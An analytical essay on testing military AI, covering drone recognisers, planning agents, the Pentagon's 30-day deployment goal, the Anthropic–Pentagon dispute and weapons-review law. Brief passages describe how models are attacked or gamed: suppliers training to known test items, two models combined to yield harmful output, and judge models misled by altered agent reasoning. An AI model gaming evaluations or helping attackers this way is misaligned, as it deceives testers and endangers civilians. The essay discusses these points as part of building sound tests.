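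The supplier may also replace the model, change its safety filters or retire the version that the army tested. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

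These difficulties are smaller when the task is narrow. If the army uses a language model only to copy grid references from patrol reports into a table, testers can score it much as they score the recogniser. An assistant that anyone can ask for anything is far harder to test.

### What the test manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, and it sets no date for an update. Many current language models fall under both exclusions because they are generative and their developers train them with reinforcement learning.

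The exclusion applies only to this manual. A language model inside an autonomous weapon would still need the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires. Its testers would have to work out for themselves what counts as a representative input, how often to repeat each question, and how to score an answer that is partly right.

No official procedure of equal standing seems to have filled the gap. The manual makes the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI, and some general guidance on AI exists. But Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found that the 240 test practices in them rested on assumptions that hold less well for agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have better methods.

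Suppliers don't have a finished testing method to hand over either. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes, which shows that the companies with the best access to these models still have trouble testing them. The failures involved cyber capabilities, so they are not evidence about military planning.

### Thirty days from release

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It makes speed of delivery a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding.

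The strategy's most direct statement about risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users and developers intend. The strategy orders measurements of deployment speed, use, effect on missions and "model objectivity", but sets no minimum reliability. The office responsible for test guidance also has the awkward additional duty of reporting every month on how fast its leading projects are moving.

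The deadline is sound in one respect: models improve fast, and an army that takes two years to approve one may give its soldiers worse answers than they could get from a model at home. A newer model might also make fewer dangerous mistakes than the one it replaces, but someone has to check this on the army's own tasks.

A month is a short time for that work. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to check each of the assistant's 5,980 answers, the checking takes 1,495 hours, which would occupy about nine people full time for the month. In May 2026 the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If all eight released a model in the same month, the checking would take nearly 70 people, even with each question asked only once. The department could cut the work by testing fewer tasks, automating the scoring,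 or allowing a new model only low-risk jobs at first.

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which followed in June, also requires agencies to move quickly. They must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", and the memorandum gave them 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that staff would not lag behind the public. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but the White House text sets no such deadline for deploying models.

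The memorandum has more on assurance than the strategy does. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, a demanding standard for any learned model. The White House sets no minimum level for reliability or robustness.

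The memorandum is clearer about who must write the test methods than about who must apply them. Its policy on assurance addresses "the national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. Later sections gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director until 3 October to produce a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same date, the defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation to two White House officials. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Outsiders may never see the methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

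Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no responsible office and directing no money to assurance. The first criticism does not account for those later orders, although the orders do not specify who must decide whether a particular model is good enough for a particular job. The second criticism is stronger, because the White House makes both research on reliability and a proposed AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations", so both depend on funding from Congress.

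### The evaluation system the Pentagon asked for

Automated testing is the obvious way to get through thousands of questions on a monthly schedule. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose an evaluation "harness", software that feeds test cases to a model, records what it does and scores the results. The unit was working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and companies had until 24 March to respond, according to Peck, a Defense News correspondent.

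The harness would have to accept models from any developer and assess each new one on release, using tests designed for particular missions. It would break broad abilities into smaller tasks that testers can measure. For the planning assistant, "choose a safe search area" might be split into finding every civilian site in a set of reports, identifying which reports are out of date, and drawing an area that avoids the sites.

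It would also test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same work. Suppose officers working alone find 90 per cent of civilian sites, the model alone finds 94 per cent, and officers using the model find 91 per cent because they stop looking for themselves. Testing only the model would then overstate the benefit of buying it.

Other trials would simulate failing networks and confused conditions with little information, and subject systems to automated attacks such as hostile prompts. The Peck article adds that the results should establish what counts as a good score, in a form that decision-makers can act on. Most official documents on military AI avoid defining a good score, so this may be the most useful item in the request.

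It is unclear whether the unit has chosen a company, and the request is not evidence that such a harness works. Using one harness for everything is also risky, because if suppliers learn what the tests contain, they can train their models to do well on them, as a developer could with the recogniser's test images. The department would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

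### Testing agents in command and control

A test harness can score written answers fairly easily, but agents also take actions, which are harder to score. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. In August, Richard and colleagues examined what evidence could support such a promise in command and control, the work of directing forces.

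A system built on a language model can be divided into three levels. The model interprets text and chooses actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that runs it step by step. The deployed system consists of one or more agents and the people and organisation around them. Good results at one level don't necessarily carry over to the next. A brigade's model might interpret every patrol report correctly, while the agent searches last month's database and an officer assumes that it searched today's.

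Testers judge the recogniser on one label, but they have to judge an agent on its whole sequence of searches, tool use and decisions, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, it gets all 50 right only about 61 per cent of the time. Real agents may do better by catching their own errors, or worse if an early error causes later ones, so testers have to measure whole sequences.

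Standard methods of choosing test cases can mislead here. Testers often group similar inputs and try one from each group. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes two moves. The first shifts a maintenance unit between two support areas. The second moves the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed. A tester might group both as "reassign a unit" and check only the first.

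Memory causes a different problem. Another agent in the paper maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval group and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes sightings with the agent's own guesses without marking which is which. After a few weeks, the agent's behaviour may depend on those guesses, even though its software has not changed since testers approved it.

The paper proposes replacing the single claim that an agent is reliable with ten narrower claims in an assurance case. The first six below mostly concern a single agent, and the last four concern agents working together. The checks are examples for the brigade's assistant.

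| Claim | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Define its job as proposing search areas in one valley, and draw test scenarios from that job |
| Testers can recognise a bad process behind an acceptable answer | Inspect every search and tool call as well as the final map |
| Fixed rules block the most serious actions | Try to make it send an area to the drone without an officer's approval |
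| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat one task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replay a recorded run, then alter one stored memory at a time |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on them | Withdraw a false report and time how long the plans based on it take to change |
| Results for separate agents still hold when they work together | Test the whole group, and vary how the agents connect |
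| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distort a message and see what the next agent does |
| Testers can trace an error to its source | Plant a known fault in one agent and follow it |
| Unplanned group behaviour comes to light | Watch for changes in how the agents share work and use tools |

The third claim has the strongest engineering support because it relies on a check like the drone's boundary monitor. An ordinary program can block any command that lacks an officer's approval, whatever the model writes. The program can't determine whether the area itself is sensible.

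Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got harmful output 43 per cent of the time by combining them. Although the experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a military planning system, it shows that testers can't assume a group of models is safe because each one is safe on its own.

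Someone also has to score all these sequences. Another language model can do this much more cheaply than officers can, and the paper reports near-human reliability on some software tasks. But in the first expert-marked comparison of such judges, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The paper therefore recommends automated judges for exploring and sorting results, but not for certification. Certification would still need a large amount of human checking, which would be hard to fit into a 30-day schedule.

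The paper sets no pass mark for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Testers describe how the agent behaves, and the official who decides on fielding judges whether that behaviour is acceptable. The evidence for each narrow claim must include a sound argument linking test conditions to real use. Where testers can't produce that evidence, they should declare the remaining doubt, name someone responsible for it and state when the existing evidence expires.

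This is a sensible way to organise a decision, but it is not yet a test procedure. The paper's conclusions come from published documents and a dozen interviews, and nobody has tried the full set of claims on a military agent. The paper also leaves out a detailed assessment of human supervision, because that needs methods from research on human performance. Departments often rely on supervision to justify using agents at all, so an official would need separate trials of the supervision before accepting the case.

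### Error rates, old and current

Few public test results cover current models' performance on military tasks. Most published scores for leading models are from tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and results from military networks may be classified. A high programming score is a reason to expect a model to be a capable planning assistant, but it doesn't measure how often the model would miss a school in a target folder.

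Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often models invent facts. Leading models gave false answers to about 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented details up to 94 per cent of the time. Suppliers have since replaced those models, so these figures shouldn't appear in a case for or against fielding a model today. But the results varied widely between tasks and models, which is still a good reason not to rely on one overall score.

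To support a fielding decision, testers would need to report each figure with the model version, the task, the tools the model had and the number of runs. For example, they might report that one version missed 12 of 2,000 civilian sites across 200 sets of real patrol reports, each run ten times. They would also need the same figure for the officers who do the job now, because a model that misses 0.6 per cent of sites is dangerous but might still miss fewer than they do.

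### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The lack of agreed tests became a practical problem in early 2026, when Anthropic and the department disagreed about what Claude should be allowed to do. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the January strategy required contracts to permit "any lawful use". Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

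Amodei refused on 26 February. Only the limit on weapons concerned reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defined these as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He did not oppose them in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but according to Amodei the department had not accepted.

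The department argued mainly about control. After an early court decision in the government's favour, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if the technology is part of its sensitive systems. He added that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

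In a memorandum explaining the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this had raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having any remote "kill switch", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

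Amodei worried that Claude might choose the wrong target, while Michael worried that something its maker did might make it unavailable or change how it behaved. Either failure could affect whether a weapon would work when needed. Neither Amodei's statement nor the reasons that Bot Mutiny quotes from the ruling include a test result.

Amodei's claim is hard to verify without figures, and it described the models of February 2026, which suppliers have since improved. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody has publicly shown a frontier model to be reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. Under Directive 3000.09, that lack of evidence is enough to justify not fielding such a weapon, because those who want to field it must show that it is reliable. A contract that permits any lawful use doesn't remove that duty.

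Michael's concern is also reasonable, but changing suppliers won't remove it, since every supplier can alter its models. NSPM-11 addresses it more directly, requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The army could meet that requirement by keeping its own fixed copy of a model, but the copy would soon fall behind the newest release, which soldiers are supposed to have within a month under the January strategy.

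The courts have split over the department's response. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of the two laws the government had used, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one.

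The majority in Washington held that the law covers a supplier's ability to change how a product works, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic can do this whenever it trains a new release, and the court did not expect the department to keep an old one forever. Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The ruling doesn't settle whether Claude could safely control a weapon, because the judges did not need to decide that.

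The exclusion remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. This matters for testing because a supplier knows more than its customers about where its model fails. A company that expects to be punished for writing "not for autonomous weapons" into a contract may leave the warning out, and the army's testers would then have to find the weakness themselves.

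## Changes to a system after approval

A certificate covers only the version of a system that testers examined, in the conditions they examined. It goes out of date once the supplier retrains the model, as does even an accurate warning about where the model fails. In the example drone's first year, the developer might retrain the recogniser, the army might fit a cheaper camera, or the enemy might start welding sheds over its tanks.

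Retraining changes the drone itself, whereas the sheds change only its surroundings, which is a form of drift. Every part of the drone is the same as on the day of approval, but it now finds 35 per cent of the tanks. Replacing the camera is a less obvious case because it does not change the recogniser's parameters, but if the new lens blurs edges slightly, the recogniser receives pictures unlike any in its training data.

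When an army fits a new camera to its drone or loads new software, it knows about the change, and that can trigger a new test. It may have no record of a change in the drone's surroundings, such as a new shed. Richard and colleagues point out that engineers normally repeat tests when a supplier declares a new release. They found no established method for setting a new baseline when a system's behaviour has changed but its configuration has not.

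### What the directive requires

Under the Department of Defense directive of January 2023, any change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational test must go through appropriate checks and tests to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and must identify any new operating states.

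An operating state is a description of the system's status, and a state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. The example drone might have four:

| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Yes, after an abort | – | Yes |
| Disarmed | No | No | No | – |

Suppose an update lets the drone land beside a road and wait for vehicles. Waiting is a new operating state, so it needs its own tests, such as whether the 40-minute timer keeps running on the ground. A different update might let the drone attack during transit. That adds no new state and changes only one entry in the matrix from "No" to "Yes", but the drone could now attack before it reaches its marked area. A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The directive makes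 DOT&E responsible for ordering these extra tests.

A table of states and transitions describes hand-written software well, but it is much less useful for a retrained recogniser, because retraining can change how a system behaves without changing any entry in the table. For example, a drone may still go from search to attack when it recognises an armoured vehicle, but after retraining it may recognise one in different images. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this change, so the general duty to check safety features after any change has to cover retraining.

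An autonomous weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Like the first review, the new one takes place before formal development and again before fielding. A military service that is unsure whether a change requires a new review can ask the directive's working group for advice.

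This rule applies to modified weapons, so it doesn't require a review if the enemy builds sheds and the army doesn't modify the drone. The service that owns the drone must still monitor it and identify when changes in the environment call for more tests, and commanders must use it consistently with its testing and approval. Those duties would probably stop a commander from flying it over snow if the approval excluded snow, but they would constrain the commander less if the approval just listed "farmland".

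### Three updates to the drone

| Update | What could go wrong | Likely tests | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault that restarts the camera in cold weather | The new code delays the abort command | Automated tests of the abort command, boundary and timer, then a few flights | No |
| Retrain the recogniser to find tanks under sheds | The drone attacks farm sheds and covered trailers | The same, plus flights past covered tanks and real farm buildings | Depends on what the first review approved |
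| Add supply lorries to the target list | The drone attacks civilian lorries | A full new test programme | Almost certainly |

The camera fix is the easiest of the three, but the term "bug fix" describes what the programmer intended and is little guide to the risk. A one-line correction to the timer would need more testing than a hundred-line change that tidies the operator's map.

The retrained recogniser is harder to classify. It has the same targets and job, but all its parameters may have changed, and the sheds are a new countermeasure. If the first approval covered armoured vehicles "under camouflage" and allowed retraining by the same method, the army could reasonably argue that it also covers the new model. That argument is much weaker if the approval named one model version. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a responsible-AI toolkit,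 recommends updating risk assessments when developers use training data outside the scope of the original set, and notes that such changes can reopen a review under the directive.

Adding supply lorries to the drone's targets also weakens an existing protection. The drone's laser check would block attacks on most lorries because of their size, so engineers would have to loosen its size limits, and a tractor that the old limits protected might fall within the new ones. Engineers therefore must review the safety case for tractors, even though nobody meant to change how the drone treats them.

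### Better on average, worse on tractors

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. If hand-written code fails a test it used to pass, the cause is usually a mistake. Retraining a model nearly always changes some of its answers, though, so an army that allowed no new errors would reject almost every update.

Training reduces the average error across all examples but guarantees nothing about any particular one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test cases that are negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on a larger dataset improved performance but produced a high negative flip rate.

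Suppose testers show the drone's old and new recognisers the same 1,000 objects:

| Object | Number | Old model right | Newly right | Newly wrong | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the open | 500 | 475 | 17 | 12 | 480 |
| Tanks under sheds | 200 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 160 |
| Cars and lorries | 250 | 245 | 4 | 3 | 246 |
| Tractors with metal canopies | 50 | 49 | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| All objects | 1,000 | 839 | 111 | 25 | 925 |

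Accuracy rises from 83.9 to 92.5 per cent, and the negative flip rate is only 2.5 per cent. But the new model mistakes 11 of 50 tractors for armour, up from 1 with the old model, because it has learned that metal roofs often have tanks under them. A briefing paper would present the new model as a clear improvement if it gave only the overall accuracy, or even if it added the flip rate, because that rate counts a missed tank the same as a tractor newly mistaken for armour, which endangers the farmer.

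The army can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group that matters. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that such regressions were common in language software and suggested that engineers can build the test set from critical use cases. For the drone, these would include tractors, ambulances, buses and any vehicle it has wrongly attacked before. Testers should also repeat the tests with disguises. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can similarly make a model less resistant to attack, so an enemy may be able to fool the new model with a trick that failed against the old one.

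Developers can reduce the number of flips, for example by blending the parameters of the old and new models, but testers still have to count them. A clean regression test is also limited evidence. If the new model identified all 50 tractors correctly, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misidentifies fewer than about 6 per cent of tractors, assuming that the 50 trials were independent. Regression tests are good for finding a model that has become much worse, but they can't show that wrongful attacks are still as rare as one in 1,000.

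### Monitoring and rollback

After fielding, the brigade can monitor the camera's images, the recogniser's detections and the drone's hits. Any one of these can mislead by itself. The sheds may look like ordinary farm buildings, so a check of the images could find nothing odd. The number of alarms would fall, but it would also fall if the enemy withdrew. To tell the difference, someone has to look at a sample of the images in which the recogniser detected no tanks.

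A monitor is more useful if the army decides beforehand what result will ground the drone. Suppose one alarm in 100 is normally wrong, and staff check 100 alarms every week. If the brigade suspends autonomous attacks whenever more than three of them are wrong, it will do so needlessly in about 2 per cent of weeks. If the true error rate rises to five in 100, the check will catch the increase in about three weeks out of four. A lower limit would catch more problems but would more often ground a drone that is working normally. The brigade would also need evidence besides the recogniser's own pictures to judge whether an alarm was wrong.

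An agent's behaviour needs monitoring as well as its inputs. Richard and colleagues cite an experimental monitor that detected changes in goals, safety violations, sudden shifts in trust and jumps in cost faster than fixed thresholds did.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. It is quick if the army has kept the old model with its code and settings, and if that model still works with the current camera. Rollback also brings back the old version's weaknesses. A brigade that reverts to the first recogniser to protect tractors will again miss most tanks under sheds, so commanders may resist the order. For an agent, restoring the old software may not be enough, because false conclusions can remain in its memory.

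### What the software rules leave open

The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway is designed for frequent releases. Programmes on it plan first and then deliver software in short cycles, with repeated automated tests. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules could handle learned models. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase. One was a targeting aid that combines images, radar and signals intelligence, and the other was a flight planner with no learned parts. They rated the guidance on five subjects, including testing and support after fielding, as explicit, partial or absent.

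The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting aid, only the guidance on testing was rated explicit, partly because of supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. A programme office that overlooks those documents could use tests meant for software that always gives the same answer to the same input.

The guidance only partly covers AI systems after fielding. Programmes must plan for new versions and long-term maintenance, but the guidance sets no clear triggers for retraining a model or seeking new authorisation, and no standard way to detect drift. Lugo and Davis warn that a team could therefore treat a materially different model as an ordinary software update. They propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require each programme's plans to state what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation.

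The study was a paper exercise in which one analyst assigned all the ratings. Neither programme reached the point of releasing an update, so the study is evidence about the guidance, not about how programmes behave. A careful programme office could write the triggers that the guidance lacks, but the drone's retraining would test this gap more than any other part of the guidance.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, may help. It came out after Lugo and Davis had collected their documents. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Pentagon organisations must verify before deployment that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and must monitor them continuously in operation. Someone still has to decide how far a benchmark may fall before the drone stops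 flying. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, which would cover the camera fix if an AI wrote it and it affected the abort command. ExecutiveGov reports that operational evaluations will also connect to the automated systems that build and deliver software.

### Fast updates and slow evidence

Advocates of fast updates usually cite the war in Ukraine, where both sides have repeatedly altered their drones to get around new jamming. The war is good evidence that armies need such updates, but showing that the updates were also safe would require comparing each new version with the one it replaced, including what each wrongly attacked. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns more generally that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it, and that a single update could set off a chain of failures.

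The drone needs 2,995 clean passes to support a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000, which takes 15 days at 20 civilian vehicles a flight and ten flights a day. If the developer retrains the recogniser every week, two newer versions will be ready before testers finish with the first. Negative flips also make it harder to use the old model's record as evidence for the new one.

The army could release updates in batches, perhaps twice a year. This would give testers enough time, but the drone might miss two out of every three tanks for months. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* instead recommends automated tests, digital twins (detailed simulations of a particular system) and independent oversight. These methods are fast enough for weekly releases, but they can't test a system against an enemy tactic that nobody has modelled yet.

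The senior officials could also approve a range of changes in advance. The directive requires no new review if an earlier approval covers the weapon, so the army could ask them to approve the drone together with set limits on retraining. The limits might fix the target list, the camera, the approved area and the boundary software, and rule out any model that does worse on tractors. The officials would then make the difficult judgement before anyone was under pressure. But a model could stay within every limit and still have a new fault that none of the tests cover.

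A graduated licence deals with that risk by giving each new version little freedom at first. Richard and colleagues recommend a similar combination of staged fielding and evidence with an expiry date, which makes fielding a continuing decision. For the drone, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the new recogniser may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Process recorded video while the old model flies | No critical group does worse than its limit |
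| Supervised | Propose targets for an operator to approve | 299 civilian vehicles passed without a wrong proposal |
| Restricted | Attack by itself where civilian vehicles are rare | 2,995 passed without a wrongful attack, counting the replays |
| Full | Attack by itself throughout the approved area | Licence lapses after 90 days, or at the first snow |

Replaying recorded video through the new model could make this fast enough to be practical. An army that flies 50,000 missions a year passes about 2,700 civilian vehicles a day, so a little over a day's video would contain the 2,995 passes. Staff would need to check the new model's alarms and have a reliable count of the traffic. The evidence would be weaker than 2,995 passes of different vehicles would provide, because the same tractors appear repeatedly. A recording also cannot show where the drone would have flown next if the new model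 had made a different choice.

The licence is also of little use against an enemy who changes tactics every two weeks, because the recogniser might be obsolete before it reaches the last stage. That may be acceptable if the supervised stage is useful enough to fight with. But a drone at that stage can't attack when jamming cuts its link to the operator, and a brigade losing ground will want to skip to a later stage. The army could have a small hand-written program check the licence before the warhead arms, so that skipping a stage would take more than an order from the brigade.

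## Legal review and international rules on testing

An order to skip a stage of testing could be illegal. The law of war prohibits attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction, and a commander who launches a drone in conditions where nobody has tested it may not know which it will hit. Lawyers are supposed to examine that risk before an army fields a weapon, and commanders must consider it again before each attack.

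### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The article doesn't specify who should do the review, how much evidence they need or whether anyone else may see the result, so a government could rely on anything from a two-page memo to a year of trials.

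The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) notes that American policy and military regulations have long required legal reviews anyway. Directive 3000.09 requires one before development and another before fielding. These reviews address much the same question as Article 36, but the Pentagon, unlike a party to the protocol, can change its requirements on its own.

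The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, holds that states must review a weapon again if a modification alters how it functions or affects what it does. Such modifications include machine learning that changes how the weapon selects targets. On this view, an army that retrained the recogniser every week to find tanks under sheds would need a legal review every week. Its lawyers would probably try to approve a range of retraining in advance instead.

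### Why lawyers need error rates

The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which are those that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a commander can carry out even with a weapon that is lawful in other circumstances.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can learn most of what matters from its design, because a soldier aims it. In the example drone, the recogniser picks which vehicle to attack, so whether the army can aim the drone at tanks depends on how often the recogniser mistakes other things for tanks and on what else is in the area.

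Suppose enemy amphibious armoured vehicles are crossing a strait, and a few have already reached the town behind the beach. The army could send the drone to the strait or the town. Its recogniser finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes one in 100 civilian boats or vehicles for armour.

| | Strait | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 40 | 4 |
| Civilian boats or vehicles | 10 | 2,000 |
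| Correct attacks expected | 38 | 3.8 |
| Wrongful attacks expected | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 0.3% | 84% |

If the army launches enough drones to search the whole town, it should expect to hit about 20 civilian vehicles and four armoured ones. The ICRC describes nearly the same case, and regards an attack as indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

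The army should expect one wrongful attack in about ten such operations over the strait. The law sets no numerical limit on this risk, and lawyers could disagree about whether it is acceptable. The army would have a stronger case if it had warned fishing boats to leave.

A reviewer could therefore approve the drone for the strait and prohibit its use in towns, which the words "some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allow. But the result depends on what the army presents as normal use. The ICRC holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, so if the army lists towns among them, the drone should fail review until they are removed.

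The table also assumes that the recogniser has the same error rate in both places, which a lawyer should not accept without evidence. Fishing boats and delivery vans look very different, and Callahan rightly argues that software for targeting at sea needs different test scenarios and data from software for dense cities, though Callahan's employer, Scale AI, builds such tests and stands to gain from the argument.

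Some targets remain hard to identify however many tests the army runs. Callahan imagines a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive, where the picture may not show who is inside. The ICRC says a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine, but fleeing civilians could easily trigger one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers. It wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. That rule would bar the army from adding requisitioned civilian lorries to the drone's target list, even if the recogniser found every one.

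A low error rate may not be enough, because commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. According to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse them from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. For example, an army might have both an autonomous drone and a version that attacks only targets an operator selects. If the radio link works and there is time to use it, a lawyer could argue that the commander must choose the operator-controlled version. To advise on this, the lawyer needs test results for both versions.

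Commanders must also call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, a judgment that no accuracy score can settle. For software that recommends attacks, Callahan suggests using test scenarios, such as a command post near a school, to check whether the software offers a smaller bomb or advises against the strike. Such tests could expose bad advice from the brigade's planning assistant, but the officers who write the answer key would first have to agree on how much harm is excessive.

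### The Red Cross argument against unpredictable weapons

The ICRC has asked states to agree limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, as ICRC (2022) recounts. Its case for prohibiting unpredictable ones runs roughly as follows:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they stay accountable for that judgement.
2. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the moment of the strike. That person therefore has to judge beforehand every strike that might follow, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.
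3. Nobody can do this without sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining what will trigger the weapon and what it will then do.
4. Some designs make that impossible. The ICRC's examples include opaque learned models, weapons that go on learning during an attack, and swarms that behave in ways nobody planned.
5. Using a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects amounts to firing blind, which the law already prohibits.

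The ICRC concludes that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design, and ban the use of any others where their effects are unpredictable. It thinks existing law leads to the same result, but wants a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires.

The dispute is mostly about what counts as predictable. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose performance is known only as a set of probabilities. But artillery officers also work with probabilities, since they know how widely shells usually scatter but not where a particular shell will land. The reply to the ICRC is that tests can give a commander similar figures for a drone, and that limits on area, time and targets reduce the number of situations those figures have to cover.

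The ICRC accepts part of this reply, saying that strikes can be judged in advance only under strict constraints. Armies already impose some of these constraints. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

The remaining disagreement is whether a measured error rate is enough when nobody can explain the individual errors. If explaining an error means giving the reason for it, the ICRC's standard would rule out the drone even over an empty strait, because nobody can trace a mistake through the recogniser's parameters. That seems too strict for a weapon that has made fewer mistakes than human gunners in tests.

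However, the comparison with artillery holds only in tested conditions. Shells scatter in a pattern that physics explains. A recogniser can identify 3,000 vehicles correctly in summer and then misidentify every tractor with snow on its roof, and an enemy can cause such errors deliberately. An error rate therefore makes the drone's effects predictable in the tested conditions but is little guide to its effects in others.

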